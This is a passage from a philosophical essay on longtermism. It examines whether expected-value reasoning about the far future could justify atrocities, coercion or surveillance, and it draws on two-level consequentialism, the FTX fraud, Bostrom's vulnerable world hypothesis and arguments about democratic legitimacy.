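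In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that side-constraints forbid only harms that we intend or use as a means. This would end the paralysis, since the shopper intends no deaths and gains nothing from them. But it would also weaken the constraints. The driver on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill the person there either, yet most people think driving on is wrong. Chappell suspects that our intuitions here depend mostly on how vivid the victim is. If we doubt that vividness should make a harm count for more, we may have to give up the constraint in the vivid cases too.

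Unruh (2020) gives a more promising reply in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*. In one case, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will very probably fall onto the road. In another, she finds a rock already there and replaces it with an identical one, which will probably fall at a different moment. If the second rock hits a car, Ann has caused that accident, but she has not put any driver in greater danger than before. Unruh argues that driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. For any particular person in the distant future, your trip is as likely to prevent a premature death as to cause one.

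Unruh develops this idea in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). If an act does not raise anyone's risk of suffering harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Going shopping is then permissible. But the constraint still fully protects the people of Germany and the nephew's aunt, because the bombing and the nephew's plan would enormously raise their risk of death.

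MacAskill and Mogensen anticipate a related reply, that an act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They answer with an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. Such an ambulance might make everyone in the town safer, but using it still seems wrong. Unruh could perhaps say that it exposes people to the new danger of being run over, even though it protects them from other dangers. The enchanted dice are harder for Unruh to explain. If they pick their victims and beneficiaries at random from the same population, rolling them leaves everyone's chance of death almost unchanged, and Unruh's principle seems to permit rolling them for a dollar. One could accept this and say we are reluctant to roll them because we picture a healthy stranger dropping dead. This result is odd, but easier to believe than the conclusion that we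 may never buy milk.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, in which the expected good of acting to improve the very long-term future may be large enough to outweigh the unpredictable deaths people's actions cause. This permits only acts done for that purpose, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Deontologists could no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding, since their own theory would require the same kind of life.

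This escape works only if causing a death counts for a finite amount, as in the calculation above. If an absolutist counted the unpredictable deaths as violations, no amount of good could excuse causing them, and the absolutist would remain paralysed. But if future good can outweigh the deaths that a shopping trip causes, it is harder to explain why future good could not also outweigh a deliberate murder, and the nephew could again argue that his aunt's death is worth the million dollars. Unruh's reply avoids this problem because it excuses the shopper without weighing anyone's death against the future.

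## Why a welfare maximiser might still keep to ordinary moral rules

Unruh's reply appeals to a constraint against doing harm, which a strict consequentialist does not recognise. But a consequentialist can still advise the nephew not to decide by calculation whether to kill his aunt. If people usually misjudge whether a particular murder would be for the best, they will do more good by keeping to the ordinary rules against killing, stealing and lying.

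This reply separates the standard of rightness, which is what makes acts right, from the decision procedure, which is the rules and habits an agent uses to choose. Producing the best consequences can be the standard even if following ordinary morality is the better procedure. Some overreaching acts might then be best for the far future, as stated in step 4 of the charge of implication, even if nobody can reliably identify them.

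### Almanacs and archangels

John Stuart Mill's critics complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill answered in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had all of human history to learn what effects different kinds of act tend to have. He compared moral rules such as "do not lie" to the almanac that sailors take to sea with the astronomical calculations already done. Sidgwick added that general happiness can be the standard for judging acts without being the motive for them, since people may produce more happiness by acting out of love for their families and friends than by aiming at everyone's happiness.

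R. M. Hare developed this idea most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, we follow simple principles learnt so thoroughly that we find breaking them repugnant. At the critical level, we choose these principles for the good they do and settle conflicts between them. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias could think critically all the time. But humans lack time and information and talk themselves into whatever suits them, so Hare advised us to do most of our critical thinking in calm moments and then stick to the principles it recommends.

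Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a good consequentialist might seldom decide what to do by weighing consequences. In his example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart because of their jobs. Linda sounds unhappy, so Juan buys a plane ticket for an extra visit, with money that a charity could have used to dig a well. Railton accepts that the trip may be the wrong act. But Juan might do less good over his whole life if he were the sort of husband who would send the money to the charity instead. Railton counts him as a "sophisticated consequentialist" as long as he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible.

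In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker argues roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. Suppose the nephew's murder really would do the most good, and that he knows this. The murder is right on Hare's and Railton's views, but Hooker can call it wrong because people would live in fear of their relatives if everyone accepted a rule permitting such murders.

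Hooker's theory therefore gives the aunt more protection, but a strict consequentialist can't adopt it. J. J. C. Smart complained that if the point of rules is to do good, it is "rule worship" to obey one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that we should accept his theory because it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals, and that it does not rest on a commitment to maximising the good. His code includes a rule to prevent disasters, which can override the others. Human extinction would be a disaster, so Hooker, like a threshold deontologist, has to decide whether a tiny chance of averting it is enough to justify a murder.

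### Naive and prudent maximisers

Chappell defends a version of the two-level view by distinguishing naive utilitarians from prudent ones. He compares the two to archers on a windy day. The naive archer aims straight at the target and misses. The skilled one allows for the wind and so may seem to aim off target, but both are trying to hit it. Similarly, a naive utilitarian adds up the obvious effects of a murder and acts on the total, while a prudent one takes into account that such totals are usually wrong.

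Chappell borrows from the philosopher J. L. Mackie a list of reasons to expect calculations that favour violating rights to be wrong. We rarely have the time or information to calculate properly, and our interests and affections distort the result. Other people may also treat a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. Chappell adds that a utilitarian who commits a crime may put others off utilitarianism, and so prevent the good those people would have done. He concludes that violating people's rights is practically guaranteed to have negative expected value, and that a utilitarian should no more think of doing it than a careful driver thinks of swerving into oncoming traffic.

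Chappell's position is bolder than Railton's. Railton allows that Juan's trip may be wrong even though Juan should remain the kind of person who takes it. Chappell thinks that once we count the evidence of our own unreliability, the consequentialist standard itself usually requires us to refuse to violate rights.

Even if he is right, these rules protect the poor from neglect no better than side-constraints do. But they may limit what morality demands of us, since one of Mackie's reasons for them is that people give up on a morality that is too demanding.

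### How much unreliability matters

Suppose that one in a thousand proposed atrocities would help the far future, and that an agent correctly approves 90% of those but wrongly approves 5% of the rest. Out of a million proposals, the agent approves 900 of the 1,000 that would help and 49,950 of the 999,000 that would not. Only 900 of the 50,850 approved atrocities, or about 1.8%, are justified, even though the agent judges most proposals correctly.

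A welfare maximiser who concludes that an atrocity is justified is probably mistaken, and when the stakes are ordinary, this is a decisive reason to refuse. Suppose an atrocity would kill a thousand people, and would save five thousand if it were justified and no one otherwise. If an agent who approves it has only about a 1.8% chance of being right, the agent can expect it to save about 90 people, far fewer than the thousand it kills.

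Counting lives in the far future changes the result. Suppose an atrocity would kill Germany's 83 million people and, if justified, would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, that reduction is worth a trillion lives. If the atrocity has only a 1.8% chance of being justified, the expected gain is still about 18 billion lives, more than two hundred times the number killed. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, the expected gain is more than 10^20. Allowing for the agent's unreliability divides the expected gain by about 56, which still leaves it far larger than the number killed on either estimate.

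The reply therefore works only if mistaken atrocities also damage the far future. Call the long-run gain from a justified atrocity G and the average long-run damage from a mistaken one D. An agent who carries out every atrocity they approve, out of a million proposals, changes the value of the far future by

900G − 49,950D.

This is negative if D is more than about 1.8% of G. The immediate deaths hardly affect the result. If a justified atrocity lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, always refusing is the better policy only if a mistaken atrocity raises that risk by at least 0.018 percentage points on average, or about one in 5,500.

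The figures are invented, but varying them shows what the reply depends on. Throughout the table, the agent recognises 90% of the atrocities that would help.

| Proposals that would help | Others wrongly approved | Approved atrocities that are justified | Damage per mistake needed for refusal to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% | 1.8% of G |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 90% of G |
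| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.0018% | 0.0018% of G |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% of G |

The more rarely an atrocity would do good, the easier it is to defend a firm rule against atrocities. If the agent makes few mistakes, the rule is better only if each mistake does almost as much damage as a justified atrocity does good.

### Whether mistakes damage the far future

People who learn that others will kill or cheat them for the greater good take precautions and stop cooperating, and this loss of trust can last a long time. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the scope of longtermism mentions the African slave trade, which seems to have lowered social trust and economic performance to this day. But that trade went on for centuries and took millions of people, whereas the bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam recovered.

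An atrocity can also corrupt the institution that carries it out. A government that kills for the sake of the future needs people willing to do the killing and ways of silencing those who object, and it may keep both after the supposed emergency ends. It also becomes worse at finding its mistakes, because the people who could point them out are afraid to. This seems a strong reason for states not to commit atrocities, but it has little bearing on a murder that nobody finds out about.

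The most serious harm from breaking ordinary moral rules would be lasting damage to values. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, agree with MacAskill that values could become locked in. They also point out that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so the accidental effects of our actions are more likely to be harmful. If people willing to commit atrocities were in charge when values became fixed, the damage could be as large as any good the atrocities were meant to achieve. But nobody knows whether values will ever become fixed, and a single crime would probably have little effect on which values prevailed.

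Longtermists face a particular difficulty here, because their argument depends on persistent states. The promised benefit of an atrocity is a lower chance of extinction, whereas the resulting loss of trust looks temporary. That loss can count for as much as the benefit only if it makes a persistent state more likely while it lasts.

A large atrocity would quite plausibly raise the risk of extinction by at least one in 5,500, because it would make states distrust each other, and states that do so find it harder to agree on arms control or cooperate in a pandemic. If Ord is right that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is one in six, and most of that risk is of extinction, an increase of one in 5,500 would make the risk only about a thousandth larger than it already is. The bombing of Germany, or a coup in a country with nuclear weapons, would surely add more than that.

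The nephew's case is less clear. On the restricted estimates, his $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. With the error rates in the table's first row, he ought to refuse only if a mistaken murder raises that risk by more than about one in 5.5 billion, and nobody can tell whether it does.

This guesswork is unnecessary when the crime is meant to help by raising money. If there is a 10% chance that the police catch the nephew, and the scandal would then cost AI safety more than $10 million in donations, he can expect the murder to lose the cause more money than it brings in. Losing a dollar from a donor matters as much to the far future as gaining one from the nephew, so the comparison doesn't depend on the number of future lives. This is the best argument a longtermist has that crimes do long-run damage on the same scale as their benefits. It is weaker for crimes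 that are very unlikely to be discovered, and it doesn't apply to a crime that would avert a catastrophe directly.

Another possibility is that longtermists should seldom base their decisions on the far future. Askell and Neth (2025), in *Longtermist Myopia*, argue that even if the future matters as much as the present, we have good reasons to focus on near-term consequences when deciding what to do, because the effects of our actions become more diffuse and harder to predict over time. If that is true of an atrocity, its supposed benefit to the far future fades along with its long-term harm, and the immediate harm is reason enough not to commit it.

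*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a short essay on this argument, finds the point about prediction the most persuasive. It questions whether all effects fade, because some actions taken now may have lasting effects if we live at a turning point in history. A fanatic would claim that the proposed atrocity is one of those actions.

Askell and Neth also appeal to moral uncertainty. According to the essay, they argue that there are many plausible reasons to discount the future and fewer not to, so a longtermist should act as if there were a small positive discount rate. At 0.1% a year, with ten billion lives a century, the whole future counts for only about 10^11 lives. But this works only if the longtermist adopts the rate. One who instead averages over the possible rates, with 10% credence in a rate of zero, still counts a tenth of 10^14 or 10^24 lives.

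### Perilous maximisation

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) warns against maximisation from inside effective altruism (EA), the movement to do as much good as possible. He argues that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing, and effective altruists are not sure. Some longtermists think a future with more people in it is better, and others think it is worse. If both groups were strict maximisers, they would have to treat each other as enemies.

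Karnofsky doubts that "just maximizing correctly" would solve the problem. He thinks honesty and keeping promises probably do serve almost any goal, but he doesn't expect that argument to convince everyone. If 80% of utilitarians concluded that their theory supported honesty and 20% concluded the opposite, the community would be unusually dishonest, and honesty might then serve the goals of the 80% less well too. He believed that effective altruists mostly behaved well, but he credited their good judgement and moderation and thought their ideas offered too little guidance.

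One reader replied that people face stronger pressures towards moderation, because they want others to like them, grew up with common-sense morality and hope to lead fairly normal lives. The reader also suggested that confusion about what is good is a safeguard, because people who are unsure hedge. This may well describe most effective altruists, but Karnofsky was worried about a minority.

### The fraud at FTX

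Two months later, FTX collapsed. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had agreed in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". The podcast's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried stipulated that the new Earth must be somewhere we could never have settled anyway, then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

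Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, but there is a 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and a near-certainty of having none.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The court found that he had assured customers that their money was safe while spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth (Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*).

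Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen follows from the theory. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value must take the bet every time, just as they must accept each of the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's example. A prudent utilitarian can say that nobody ever faces such a bet with the odds known for certain, but must still take it within the hypothetical.

*Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, written soon after FTX collapsed, points out that many risky actions can leave the world far worse off than doing nothing. Someone who gambles with their own profits for charity may end up with nothing to give, but Bankman-Fried took customers' deposits, which ruined other people and harmed the causes he supported. The philosopher Crary (2023) reports that FTX's charitable Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective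 Altruism and $15 million to another organisation that MacAskill advised. The fraud may have brought such causes money for a time, but they lost funding and trust when it came to light.

Much of this seems to have been due to Bankman-Fried himself. The writer Nate Silver, who interviewed him for a book, told Fortune (2024) that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" yet willing to gamble everything. The purchases listed by the court do not seem intended to help future generations, although he told Cowen that he funded lobbying for pandemic preparedness. Bernard Madoff ran an even larger fraud without any theory about the far future. MacAskill has since argued that most fraudsters do not weigh costs and benefits at all, though Bankman-Fried's colleagues admitted knowing that what they did was wrong.

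Moral rules are supposed to guard against bad judgement. Someone who estimates odds as badly as Sam Bankman-Fried did, but believes in a firm constraint against theft, still has a reason to leave customers' deposits alone. The appeals court took a similar view of the law. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, it held that his claim that he could have repaid customers in full did not matter. To a strict consequentialist, the chance of repaying them matters a great deal. If he had secretly taken a smaller share of the deposits and bought safe bonds, he would have been much more likely to get away with it, and a prudent utilitarian might struggle to explain why it was wrong.

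After FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that effective altruists had emphasised integrity and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that they should "strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked how a movement with utilitarian origins could accurately say this. Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* notes that the statement struck some people as odd.

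Someone can consistently oppose a way of reasoning and still believe that consequences determine whether an act is right, and MacAskill is not a strict consequentialist anyway. He had thought worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas were speculative and unlikely to come true, but admitted that he was probably wrong. Karnofsky later said that the reassuring part of his essay would be quite different if he rewrote it.

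### When the rules stop protecting people

The most obvious objection to the two-level view is that its protection against atrocities depends on how well agents can forecast. If forecasting improved enough, an agent could move from the first row of the table to the second, where almost half of the atrocities it approves are justified. Hare's archangel, who never makes mistakes, would not need a rule against murder.

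Hare replied that we are not archangels and should not test principles meant for ordinary life against fantastic cases. Chappell adds that moderate deontologists also allow exceptions in extreme emergencies. These are fair replies about archangels, but a person who wrongly believes they have become reliable is more worrying. MacAskill wrote after the fraud that people who think they are the exception are duping themselves, but those people are the least likely to believe him.

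Beliefs about timing can also weaken the reasons for following ordinary moral rules. Much of the value of trust and good institutions lies in their effects over many years. Someone convinced that humanity will probably die out within five years, and that a crime could prevent it, has little reason to worry about public trust fifty years from now. Longtermists who think we are living through a "time of perils", a temporary period of high risk, are therefore more exposed to the temptation to break the rules than people who expect the danger to last, even though on their view there is more of a future to protect.

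### Government House

If most people misapply consequentialism, perhaps they would do more good if they didn't believe it. Sidgwick accepted this, and wrote that on utilitarian principles it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach one group what would be wrong to teach another. He added that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret.

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. It makes utilitarianism the morality of an elite, who understand the real reasons for the rules that everyone else simply follows. Parfit considered a milder version, in which nearly everybody forgets consequentialism and a few people keep the evidence of what happened in case the new morality turns out disastrous. He stressed that these few need not hold any power.

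Longtermism makes secrecy more tempting because so much more is at stake. If honesty about the theory in public made extinction even slightly more likely, a strict consequentialist would have to lie about the theory. Chappell thinks honesty does no such harm, since a prudent utilitarian can say openly that crude calculation is unreliable and that everyone, including utilitarians, should keep to the rules. Karnofsky is less confident. He argues that spreading the goal of maximising something can be bad for that goal, which would give maximisers a reason to advocate something else.

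Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, also questions whether it would count against a theory if people did better not to believe it, since a belief can be both dangerous and true. This seems right, but it only defends the theory's truth. If a longtermist tells us they would never sacrifice us for the future, and we know their theory might require them to say this whether or not it was true, we have less reason to believe them than to believe someone who simply thinks murder is wrong.

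### The aunt's complaint

Suppose all the empirical claims are true, and a nephew spares his aunt because murdering her would do more harm than good in the long run. She might still feel that he has left out the main reason not to kill her, that her life is her own.

A consequentialist counts her death as bad for her. But on the restricted estimate, the $1 million would save a million lives in expectation, so her loss offsets only a millionth of the benefit. Nearly all of the case against killing her must therefore rest on lost donations, damaged trust and the chance that he has miscalculated. By comparison, if a surgeon is considering killing one patient to save five others, the patient's loss offsets a fifth of the benefit.

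*The alienation objection* (Chappell 2023) explores two defences against the related charge that abstract theories alienate us from what we hold dear. Consequentialists can adopt other motives, as Railton's Juan does, or they can regard concern for particular people as part of what it means to care about everyone's welfare. The nephew could then spare his aunt because he loves her, without thinking about AI safety. But if he is a sophisticated consequentialist, he must be ready to change if he comes to believe that loving her makes him do less good. With the far future at stake, that could happen if his affection led him to give slightly less to AI safety.

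## Coercion, democratic consent and control over the future

The aunt's complaint is partly that her nephew would have no right to decide whether she lives, even if he had calculated correctly. Citizens of a longtermist state could make a similar complaint even if the state never killed anybody, because a few people would be deciding how everyone else must live, and perhaps what kind of future there will be, without asking them. This kind of overreach is harder to rule out than murder, because states already coerce people to prevent disasters, and most of us think they sometimes should.

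### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, almost anyone could have destroyed a city.

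Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

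*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But a few may be enough to cause one, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

His discussion of how to stop them includes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that are always on. Software flags suspicious behaviour to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. Some dangers would also require global governance strong enough to compel states, including a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected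 their privacy. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom does not recommend building any of this now. He says that the hypothesis gives us a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen policing and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers no judgement on the overall balance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the proposal, acknowledges this. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests modest first steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

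Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because the system would take years to build and a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might give only days of warning. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk, but says the risk might be worth taking.

This argument doesn't require longtermism, since the deaths of 15% of the people now alive would be reason enough to consider drastic measures. A larger future also doesn't automatically strengthen the case. Suppose the system would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raise the risk of a permanent tyranny by two, and that a future under the tyranny would be worth half as much as a free one. The two effects would cancel whether the future held 10^14 lives or 10^24.

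But if the future is large, the harm of making eight billion people live under constant observation, perhaps for the rest of their lives, counts for very little beside a small change in either risk. A longtermist maximiser would take seriously the danger that the tags pose to later generations, but would give almost no weight to what they do to the people wearing them.

### Whose values decide

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to letting a small group's contested values guide such judgements. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for humans to become, or be replaced by, enhanced beings.

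These values affect what counts as a disaster. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its technological potential. Many people would call that a success. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. They add that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with a good deal of money from technology billionaires. They grant that an unrepresentative view may still be true, but they object to its holders deciding which risks everyone else must run.

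Critics reject the defence that Bostrom's surveillance proposal is only a thought experiment. They point out that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views.

Their main fear, which they share with Torres and Singer, is that others will use the threat of extinction to justify almost anything. Governments often respond to danger by taking emergency powers and keeping them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for severity, though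 this does not prove the provisions caused the deaths.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing existential risk and ordinary citizens to approve them. They think voters would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future.

One reply is that a field can hold unusual values without ruling anyone. People who care about animals or opera also gather in their own organisations, and society may benefit when different moral communities specialise. This reply works well for researchers and for donors who spend their own money. It works less well for people who advise governments, as existential risk scholars increasingly do, though governments can still reject their advice and voters can remove those governments. The complaint is strongest against policies that voters could not later undo.

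The alternative Cremer and Kemp prefer also requires coercion. They want scholars to consider banning dangerous technologies, and they cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on the military use of weather. But a treaty between states is far easier to enforce than a ban on something people could build in a kitchen. If Bostrom's black ball exists, a ban might need much of the policing that Cremer and Kemp oppose.

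Democratic approval would not protect everyone either. Bostrom predicts that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If so, those innocent people need a right against imprisonment that a majority cannot vote away.

### What citizens would pay for

A government could avoid imposing longtermism on its citizens by spending only as much on catastrophe prevention as citizens would want for their own sakes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) that this would still mean spending much more than governments do now.

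They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and rely mainly on Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

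Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI figure is especially speculative and that the risk may vary by decade, but they think much lower estimates would often support the same policies. Standard cost-benefit analysis puts a price on small reductions in people's risk of death. Suppose the price is $10 million for each expected death averted, and a programme lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, the programme would save about 190,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $1.9 trillion.

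Suppose that one in a hundred of the catastrophes it prevents would have caused extinction. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the same programme saves another billion lives in expectation. At the same price per life, they are worth $10^16, or about a century of world output. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". It supports doing more to prevent catastrophes, but also imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Most citizens would not accept this because they care too little about whether future generations exist, so a democratic government cannot use the argument to set its policy.

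Citizens may want humanity to survive for other reasons, such as loyalty to what earlier generations built. Those reasons need not lead to extreme demands, but they don't determine where a government should stop spending. Shulman and Thornley propose a limit. A government should fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test for its present citizens, plus whatever those citizens will pay for out of concern for the future. Longtermists may try to persuade them to pay for more, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. This is rather like a cap on sacrifice for a whole country, set by citizens' own preferences.

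Shulman and Thornley also estimate that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. If so, there is little to gain from coercion. But a strict maximiser would still want the small further reduction, and would respect the limit only while breaking it did more harm than good. Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit to the limit in politics, and the public would be safer if longtermists kept that commitment for its own sake.

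### Legitimacy and the votes of the unborn

A government can use a cost-benefit test to decide how much to spend, but not to settle who has the right to govern. Legitimacy conflicts with longtermism more starkly than the other political values that Barrett and Schmidt compare with it. On the usual theories, a state has the right to rule only if its people consent, if its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Few citizens currently consent to longtermist priorities, vote for them or agree with them.

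Some threats to the far future also endanger people now alive, and measures against those threats could be legitimate on ordinary grounds. To defend other measures, a longtermist might adapt Ross Mittiga's argument that a grave enough emergency, such as climate change, can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate. But the far future is always at stake, so the emergency would never end. Barrett and Schmidt reply that few theorists think a state can acquire the right to rule by doing enough good, and that a permanent emergency should alarm longtermists themselves because it might lock in bad values or a totalitarian government.

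One could instead argue that democracy already requires us to count future people, since our decisions affect them and they have no vote. Taken literally, this would mean giving each of them a vote. If there were 10^14 future people, everyone now alive would make up less than 0.01% of the electorate. Since future people cannot cast their votes, whoever cast them on their behalf would have complete control.

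Barrett and Schmidt describe two obstacles to such an arrangement. The non-identity problem makes it unclear whom our decisions affect, and Ludvig Beckman argues that we do not rule future people, because they can repeal our laws. Beckman's argument does not cover extinction or a permanent dictatorship, which nobody could reverse, but it suggests a sensible compromise in which an official speaks for future generations without being able to overrule the present one.

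Whether freedom is a firmer barrier depends on what freedom is. If it means having many options, and the aim is to promote it, then the freedom of 10^14 future people could outweigh ours, just as their welfare could. Philosophical republicans think you are also unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. On this view, Bostrom's unused surveillance system would reduce people's freedom from the day it was ready, unless they could control those able to activate it. Libertarians who treat rights as constraints would object to more of his proposal, though many of them also make exceptions for catastrophes.

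Barrett and Schmidt think longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than weaken it. Democracies seldom fight each other, and the one systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found that performance correlated strongly with democracy. These findings matter a great deal if, as John Halstead argues, nearly every major theory of democracy allows us to set democratic procedures aside when the stakes are high enough and another procedure would do better.

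It is hard to know whether another procedure would do better. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, majorities are more reliable than individuals if each voter is more likely than not to be right. If 1,001 people vote independently, the majority is right about 74% of the time when each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 26% of the time when each has a 49% chance. Nobody knows which case applies to questions about the next million years. But as Barrett and Schmidt point out, experts may be hardly better than the rest of us at answering such questions, which weakens the case for putting experts in charge.

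### One plan for the cosmos

A total utilitarian might think that all this concerns only the means. Some arrangement of the universe would contain the most welfare, so it may seem best to find it and impose it everywhere.

MacAskill (2025) gives this thought some support in *Better Futures*. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, the future will be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to our survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that the future is the best feasible one if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. MacAskill's own estimates are close to these.

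The second essay in the series, written with Fin Moorhouse, explains why the future might fall so far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people who have abolished war and restored nature. It could still miss almost all the possible value if, for example, a galaxy full of flourishing lives would be billions of times better. Even a vast civilisation could fail by mistreating digital minds, misunderstanding what makes a life go well, or letting the first arrivals seize the resources of space. They suggest that such factors multiply, so a future that scored 50% on each of five would achieve only about 3% of the possible value.

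If they are right, we should *hope* for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might be wrong to *choose* the gamble, because it imposes a huge risk on other people. A strict consequentialist cannot accept this qualification, and would have to take the gamble on behalf of everyone alive if it were on offer.

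MacAskill thinks committing ourselves to one vision of the future now would be a great mistake, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He thinks we should instead aim for "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes. This would plausibly involve very low existential risk, many moral views flourishing side by side, and major decisions made after careful reflection.

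People with different values might reach a good future by bargaining. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that rivals can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control. If one group cares mainly about preserving Earth and another about creating happy beings in distant galaxies, each can have nearly all it wants. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that a minority who want what is truly best could achieve a great deal this way. But compromise also rewards extortion. A group can threaten to create something terrible unless the others meet its demands, and such threats could cancel or reverse the gains.

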